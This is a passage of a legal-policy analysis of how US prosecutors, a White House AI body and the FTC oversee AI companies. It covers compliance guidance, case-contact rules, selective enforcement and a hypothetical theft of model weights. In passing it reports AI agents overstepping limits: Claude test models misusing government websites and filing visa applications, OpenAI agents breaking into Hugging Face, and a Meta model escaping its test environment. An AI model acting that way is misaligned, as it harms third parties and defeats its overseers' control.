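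Calling the accord "informative" does not make it binding. But if prosecutors investigate a signatory for another reason, they can now ask why it skipped a safeguard that its own chief executive endorsed at the White House. Answering that the safeguard was voluntary would do little to show that the company's program was well designed. A signatory that kept its promises would have useful evidence in its favor.

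The signature might also matter in proving intent. The accord commits developers to making sure that their models do not enter other systems in unintended ways, so a signatory could not easily claim later that it was unaware of the danger. As with the earlier escapes, this would show awareness of a general risk, and prosecutors would still need to prove what someone knew about the particular crime.

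The accord's implications for companies that did not sign it are less clear. The guidance also applies to companies that only use AI, such as a trucking firm with a scheduling agent. Because such a firm does not train frontier models, it would make little sense to hold it to a standard of internal auditors, outside evaluators and a board committee. Prosecutors are supposed to judge a company's controls by the risks of its work, which should protect the trucking firm, but the guidance leaves that judgment to them.

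### How much pressure the guidance puts on companies

Blanche's memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular technology, testing method, recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure. The department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Blanche took the same position on cryptocurrency in April 2025, when he was deputy attorney general. His memorandum "Ending Regulation By Prosecution" told prosecutors not to use criminal cases to impose rules on cryptocurrency businesses.

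Lawyers who advise companies tend to treat the department's compliance guidance almost as a rulebook. The Volkov Law Group wrote in *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* that it "carries talismanic significance", and Benesch, in *DOJ Adds AI Considerations to Its Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), called it a key tool for changing how corporations behave. After the 2024 update, Appel told readers in *DOJ updates ECCP to include AI risks, whistleblower protections* that companies under prosecution "must show" robust compliance for any AI they used or risk harsher treatment. The trade press read the new memorandum the same way, as the title of Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) shows. These firms and publications sell compliance advice, so they have some interest in making the guidance sound important.

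They are probably still right, because judges rarely review a decision to charge, and a charge can ruin a company before any appeal. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, and the Supreme Court's reversal in 2005 came too late to save it. A company that depends on federal contracts can lose them if it is indicted. A cautious board will therefore have the company keep logs even when the law doesn't require them.

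Companies have a limited legal defense. The department recently revised its policy on guidance from government agencies. Vela argued in *DOJ Policy Creates New Defense For Physicians, Health Cos* that healthcare companies could use the revision to challenge cases built on Medicare guidance, because such guidance is not law. An AI company could make the same argument if prosecutors treated a missing log as an offense. The argument would help little in a settlement, where prosecutors would charge ordinary fraud and use the missing log only to set the terms.

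The department answers that the guidance helps companies. Woodward, the task force's other leader, said the guidance was meant to encourage the safe adoption of AI and to "provide predictability" about how the department would assess companies. In practice, the task force's aim of supporting innovation means that a business that was afraid to use an AI agent now knows that one surprising act by the agent will not make the business a criminal. The business can also choose safeguards that suit its size. The guidance is consistent with the president's view, which the department quoted in January, that AI companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation".

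This predictability is limited, though, because the main standards are "reasonable" and "appropriate," which prosecutors in different offices may apply differently until some cases establish what they mean. A large company can pay lawyers to guess how the standards will be applied, but a small one may buy too many safeguards or none.

Some critics worry that the guidance puts too little pressure on companies. Smalley notes that it came out while the administration faced a backlash from the public and some Republican lawmakers over its hands-off approach to AI. These critics consider the guidance a weak substitute for safety rules because it describes what prosecutors would like to see but disclaims any power to require it. It also does nothing about dangerous products that break no existing law.

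The guidance's effect also depends on whether companies expect prosecutors to act on it. On Sunday, December 6, three days after issuing the guidance, Blanche repeated that the department had no evidence against Nvidia. He also defended the company's compliance program and called Nvidia a "good corporate citizen", according to Compliance Week's *Blanche defends Nvidia compliance program, blames third parties for chip diversion* (2026). He may well be right about Nvidia, but he did not need to judge its program publicly before the smuggling investigation was finished. A prosecutor who later found fault with the program would have to contradict the attorney general.

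## How policy and enforcement are divided between the two bodies

The Force appears to coordinate AI policy across the federal government, while the task force coordinates investigations and lawsuits within the Justice Department. No known published document sets out this division, so outsiders must infer it from announcements and the two bodies' actions. Dille described the task force's role in November. The Force's role is less clear. The day after Trump announced the Force, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he had not said what powers it would have.

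The Force's clearest assignment is policy work that does not require investigating companies. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine the federal government's responsibility, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The deadline is February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement on October 4.

The Force has followed this division less closely. On October 9, Anthropic told it that Claude models had misused government websites. One test model, for example, had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form. The Force's leaders issued a statement the same day that called the activity "unauthorized and fraudulent" and told all AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full.

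The Force's leaders used the word "fraud" within hours of hearing from the company, although prosecutors have to prove fraud, including intent to deceive. But the leaders also told companies to cooperate with "federal and state law enforcement authorities", which suggests they saw enforcement as other people's job. They named no penalty for companies that stay silent. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

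### Legal limits on the Force's leaders

The Force cannot indict or sue anyone. Federal law reserves the government's lawsuits for Justice Department lawyers working under the attorney general, unless Congress has made an exception. A grand jury must vote for a felony indictment, and a government prosecutor must sign it. If the Force wants a company charged, it has to persuade the department or ask the president to order it.

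Jay Clayton, its chair, could bring charges in his previous job, and his office in Manhattan charged the alleged server smugglers in March. He lost that power when the Senate confirmed him as director of national intelligence (Law360, *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton As National Intelligence Chief*). The director sets priorities for the intelligence agencies and oversees their shared budget, but cannot make arrests, issue grand jury subpoenas or file charges.

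The agencies he oversees also face legal limits on law enforcement work. In 1947, Congress barred the CIA from having police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, lets intelligence agencies help investigate foreign spying and lend technical experts to the police, among other things. By statute, they may also collect information abroad about foreigners when a law enforcement agency asks. They generally may not spy on an American AI company to gather evidence for a prosecutor.

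These limits exist because intelligence agencies collect information under looser rules than the police. Investigators need a judge's warrant for a wiretap in a criminal case, but an intelligence agency can intercept a foreign official's calls abroad without one. If one US official could both order such an interception and bring the charge, the warrant requirement would offer little protection. The FBI does both intelligence and police work, but it is part of the Justice Department, and its agents answer to the attorney general.

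Clayton can still have a large influence on prosecutions. In July 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, publicized material that she said showed wrongdoing by intelligence officials. She had no power to open a criminal case, but the Department of Justice responded by setting up a group to assess her evidence and investigate "potential next legal steps", according to its *Justice Department Announces Formation of Strike Force to Assess Evidence*. Attorney General Bondi thanked Gabbard for her "partnership", the word Blanche later used about Clayton.

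### The Federal Trade Commission as a second route

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Curi and colleagues list him as one of the Force's three co-chairs, alongside Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Congress gave the FTC its own power to demand evidence and bring civil cases against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Ferguson's seat therefore gives the Force a second route to enforcement, one that starts outside the Justice Department.

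The FTC has been using those powers against AI developers. It opened an investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

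On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands but did not name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic was pitching its stock to investors that day and told them the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

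The request for marketing material points to deception, the easier legal theory. A company deceives consumers if it makes a misleading claim that matters to their decisions, so the FTC could compare what Anthropic and OpenAI promised about safety with what happened. Unfairness is harder to establish because the FTC would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits did not outweigh. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the obvious victim was another company, so harm to consumers may be difficult to prove.

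A senior FTC official told the New York Post that the agency did not need to wait for new legislation and was not asking the companies to stop or change anything, according to 杨's Chinese account of the interview, *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*. Ferguson has argued that AI companies want burdensome regulation because it would keep out competitors. He sees enforcing existing laws as an alternative to writing new rules. He can argue for that policy on the Force and carry it out at the FTC.

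The investigation also covers METR, a Berkeley organization that evaluates AI models. The accord's six signatories have promised to hire outside auditors or evaluators by December 31. A company might hesitate to choose one that Ferguson is investigating, even if it is well qualified.

There is no evidence that the Force prompted the FTC's investigation or its demands for documents. The investigation began months before the Force existed. The FTC sent the demands the day before the Force was due to meet, but the timing is weak evidence of a link because the FTC had already said it was drafting them.

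The second route can also lead back to the Justice Department. The FTC can sue for an injunction or order a company to stop a practice, but in most cases it must offer the attorney general the first chance to sue for civil penalties. It cannot prosecute crimes, so it has to refer suspected ones to the department. Trump seemed to expect referrals. 杨 reported that in a Fox News interview the weekend before he signed the accord, Trump suggested that violations would go quickly to the department and that companies might be liable for hacking by rogue agents. Such a referral would naturally go to the task force.

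### How far the president controls the FTC

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president. Its commissioners serve fixed terms, and under the FTC Act a president can remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of these grounds. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let her removal take effect while the case continued, and that December it heard arguments on whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

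Ferguson would have little independence even if the old rule survived in full. The president chooses the chairman from among the commissioners and can give the post to another commissioner at any time. A February 2025 executive order also requires independent agencies to consult the White House on their priorities and bars their staff from advancing an interpretation of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. Blanche could therefore tell the FTC's lawyers how to interpret the law, to the extent that the order is valid.

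The main checks on Ferguson are the commission's voting rule and the courts. He needs a majority of the sitting commissioners to bring a case. A company that refuses to answer a civil investigative demand faces no penalty until the FTC persuades a federal judge to enforce it. The president has no control over the states, and on October 14, the day the demands went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

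### What can pass through the link

Much of what the task force and the Force might share is uncontroversial, most clearly information about threats. Since the September 11 attacks, Congress has required the attorney general to share foreign intelligence found in criminal investigations with the head of the intelligence community. Even grand jury evidence, which prosecutors must normally keep secret, can go to intelligence and national security officials if it concerns foreign intelligence and helps them do their jobs. Clayton would qualify, but Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, probably would not, so the task force cannot simply brief the whole Force.

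Legal advice is also routine, and the department regularly comments on draft legislation for the White House. Nobody's guilt or innocence depends on either.

Policy priorities come from the White House, and an instruction to concentrate on chip smuggling, a type of crime, would be normal. Officials may also describe an order to pursue a type of organization as a priority, but such an order can come close to choosing defendants. Talking Points Memo's *DOJ Taps Gang, Terrorism Prosecutors to Crack Down on Political Groups* reported that the Justice Department had assigned two prosecutors to carry out a White House directive.

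That distinction is unusually hard to keep in AI because only a handful of American companies build frontier models. Prosecutors handle thousands of health care fraud cases, so a White House official can ask for more of them without meaning anyone in particular. But if someone on the Force says that developers whose models submit false visa applications deserve harsher treatment, everyone present will know which company they mean.

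Discussing particular cases is contentious because the White House has interests that should not affect them. Officials there may want a company's support, dislike its chief executive, or need its product for a military program. None of this is evidence of a crime, but prosecutors who hear about it may be influenced even without an order.

### The White House contacts policy

For decades, the department managed this problem with rules on who in the White House could talk to whom in the department about particular cases. The rules grew out of the Nixon years. In 1971, President Nixon phoned Deputy Attorney General Richard Kleindienst and ordered him to drop an antitrust appeal involving the conglomerate ITT. Kleindienst later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for misleading a Senate committee about White House pressure in the case. In 1978, Attorney General Griffin Bell announced that communications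 from the White House or Congress about cases should go to the department's top officials, who could shield the lawyers handling them.

Later administrations tightened or loosened the rules. Under President Clinton, four people in the White House could discuss cases with three in the Justice Department. Under George W. Bush, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse counted more than 400 people in the White House who could do so. Attorney General Michael Mukasey restricted these contacts again in 2007, after a scandal over the firing of US attorneys.

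Attorney General Eric Holder's 2009 memorandum is the most useful for judging the new link because it sets precise limits. Only the attorney general or the deputy attorney general could begin a conversation with the White House about a pending or possible criminal case, and only with the president, the vice president, the White House counsel or the counsel's principal deputy. The associate attorney general could also take part in conversations about civil cases. White House national security staff could discuss matters such as counterespionage more freely, but not cases already in court. The first Trump administration adopted similar limits in 2017, and Attorney General Merrick Garland's 2021 memorandum had the same basic structure.

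Holder's rules would have made the link a poor channel for discussing cases. Woodward could have talked to the White House about a civil suit against an AI company but could not have opened a conversation about a criminal case. Weiss could not have done either. Clayton was not on the list for the White House side, although many of his conversations about foreign spies would have fallen under the national security exception or ordinary intelligence work.

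It is unclear which rules apply now. A memorandum like Garland's normally stays in force until an attorney general withdraws or replaces it, but no known document says whether it governs the task force, or whether the Force counts as part of the White House under its terms. J News Network's account of the November release mentions no limit on discussing cases. In the Department of Justice's December release, Blanche referred only to "our interagency partners".

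Recent conduct suggests that any remaining rule is weak. In September 2025, Trump urged Bondi on social media to act against former FBI director James Comey and other opponents. A grand jury indicted Comey five days later. A judge dismissed the case that November because the prosecutor who obtained the indictment held her post unlawfully. A contacts policy would have made little difference, since Trump's message was public and every version of the policy let the president speak to his attorney general.

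A contacts policy is also easy to break without consequences. It is an internal rule, so the attorney general can waive it, and a defendant generally can't have a case dismissed because someone violated it. Federal prosecutions have no equivalent of the 1998 law that makes it a crime for the president, the vice president and most senior officials to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer.

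### What *Trump v. United States* decided

The Supreme Court greatly strengthened the president's legal position in *Trump v. United States* (2024). A special counsel had charged Trump with trying to overturn the 2020 election. Part of the indictment alleged that he pressed Justice Department officials to open sham investigations of election fraud and, when the acting attorney general resisted, threatened to replace him.

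The Court held that Trump was absolutely immune from prosecution for those discussions. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that investigating and prosecuting crimes is the job of the executive branch, which has "exclusive authority and absolute discretion" to decide whom to prosecute. He also reasoned that a president may discuss such decisions with his attorney general. The allegation that the proposed investigations were shams did not remove the immunity. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling protected even corrupt uses of official power.

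Trump therefore could not be prosecuted for telling Blanche to charge an AI company or to leave one alone. But the ruling is narrower than some of its language suggests. It concerns the president's criminal liability, so it gives no immunity to Blanche, Woodward or Clayton. An attorney general can still adopt the contacts policy, and defendants keep their constitutional rights, including the right not to be singled out for an improper reason.

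### The dispute over selective enforcement

Critics of close coordination fear that it will encourage the government to punish some AI companies and spare others for the same conduct. The Force deals constantly with the leading developers. It wants them to report incidents, hire auditors and keep America ahead of China. If its members can also discuss criminal cases, a possible charge becomes something to bargain with, even if nobody says so. In 1940, Attorney General Robert Jackson warned federal prosecutors that the law contains so many crimes that a prosecutor can pick a person first and then find an offense. An AI developer with millions of customers and several escaped models would be easy to target this way.

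Anthropic thinks it is already a target. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety. The filing does not name Trump, but Axios thought the subtext was clear, as quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Curi wrote that the FTC's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the warning. The company was already in conflict with the Pentagon, where Michael, who later became a co-chair of the Force, said in early September that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk. He said this even though the commerce secretary had indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon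 battle continues* (2026).

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Companies list every plausible danger in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Anthropic had also just admitted that its models misused government systems, which would attract investigators under any president. OpenAI received the same kind of demand for documents.

Meta is a better test of whether enforcement is selective. It also disclosed over the summer that a model had reached beyond its test environment, yet the FTC has not confirmed sending it a demand. The FTC says more demands will follow, and Meta's incident may have been less serious. But if the incident proves comparable and Meta never receives a demand, the suspicion of selective enforcement will be much harder to dismiss. Blanche's public praise for Nvidia during a smuggling investigation raises the same concern, because enforcement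 can also be selective by favoring a company.

Defenders of coordination cite the Constitution, which gives the executive power to one president and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. They see policy and prosecution as parts of the same job. Justice Antonin Scalia made the classic argument in his lone dissent in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), a case about prosecutors whom the president could not freely dismiss. He argued that voters can punish a president who abuses the power to prosecute but cannot punish an independent prosecutor who does so.

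The defenders also point out that if the Force told developers to report every incident immediately, and prosecutors then used the reports to charge the companies that obeyed, developers would soon stop reporting. How much protection an honest report deserves is a question of both policy and enforcement, so the department cannot sensibly decide it without talking to the Force.

The constitutional argument gives stronger support to the view that the president may coordinate than to the view that he should discuss individual companies. Voters can hold a president responsible only for what they can see, and conversations about an open investigation are usually secret. A published contacts policy would reduce his authority only slightly, because he could still override it. It would make clear who had spoken to whom and leave the Force free to discuss incident reporting in general.

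Courts offer companies limited protection against selective prosecution. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required defendants who make this claim to show that the government spared others in a similar position and acted from an improper motive, such as race, religion or the exercise of a constitutional right. Defendants need some evidence of both even to obtain the government's records. An AI company would struggle to find a comparable developer that was spared, because there are so few frontier developers and their incidents differ so much.

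AT&T tried something similar in a civil case. The department sued in 2017 to block the company's purchase of Time Warner, the owner of CNN, a network Trump often attacked. AT&T suspected that he was behind the suit and asked for records of White House communications with the department. The judge refused because AT&T had not shown that the government had singled it out. AT&T later won the case on antitrust grounds, so the court never decided whether the White House had influenced the suit.

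### A hypothetical case: the stolen model

In this invented case, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts messages in which foreign intelligence officers discuss the weights of an unreleased American model. The officers copied the weights from the developer's servers with an employee's help. The NSA's report on the messages could lead to an indictment as follows.

1. **The report.** NSA analysts decide what to write and who needs it. Because American companies have privacy protections under surveillance rules, the report would usually say "a US company" unless readers need the name to understand it. Clayton can brief the president and set collection priorities, such as finding out whether the same service has attacked other developers.

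2. **The referral.** Under Executive Order 12333, the heads of intelligence agencies must report certain possible crimes to the attorney general, and espionage is among them. The NSA would send this one to the National Security Division. Neither Clayton nor the Force may keep it from prosecutors because a diplomatic solution looks more convenient, though the president could instruct the attorney general to wait.

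3. **The policy response.** The Force can begin work immediately. It might propose warning other developers, and Bessent might consider sanctions. The president decides whether to confront the foreign government. None of these steps needs proof that would satisfy a jury.

4. **The investigation.** The FBI decides whether to open a case, under guidelines from the attorney general. Agents tell the developer about the theft and ask for its server logs. If the developer refuses, prosecutors can issue a grand jury subpoena, or a judge can approve a search warrant. The employee's home and private messages also require a warrant.

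5. **The coordination.** The task force can put the National Security Division in touch with the local US attorney and with civil lawyers. Suppose the developer had promised a federal agency that its security was much better than it was. The developer would then be both the victim of a theft and a possible defendant under the False Claims Act. Woodward and Weiss could propose which matter goes first. It is unclear who would decide if the US attorney disagreed.

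6. **The secrets.** The intercepted messages are the best evidence, but using them would show the foreign service that the NSA can read its mail. Clayton has a legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods, and he and the NSA may object. If the agency collected the messages under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general must also approve their use in a criminal case. Prosecutors would try to prove the theft from the developer's logs instead. If they couldn't, the objection might end the case unless the president overruled it. Clayton cannot start a prosecution, but he may be able to prevent one.

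7. **The timing.** The president is about to meet the foreign country's leader and wants no charges before the summit. Holder's rules would probably have allowed the conversation, since the matter is counterespionage and no case is in court. After *Trump v. United States*, the president could not be prosecuted for asking. Blanche could agree, argue or resign. A delay for diplomacy is easy to defend. A request to drop the employee because the developer's chief executive is a friend would be much harder to defend, and it could arrive through the same channel.

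8. **The charge.** The US attorney and the National Security Division decide which offenses the evidence supports. Economic espionage needs approval from a senior official in Washington, and after the Ding ruling that official would want solid proof of the link to a foreign government. The foreign officers' own messages would supply it, if prosecutors may use them. Without them, the division might settle for trade secret theft. Prosecutors then present the case to a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, at least 12 of whom must vote to indict. A prosecutor signs the indictment. The foreign officers will probably never appear in court, but the FBI can arrest the employee that day.
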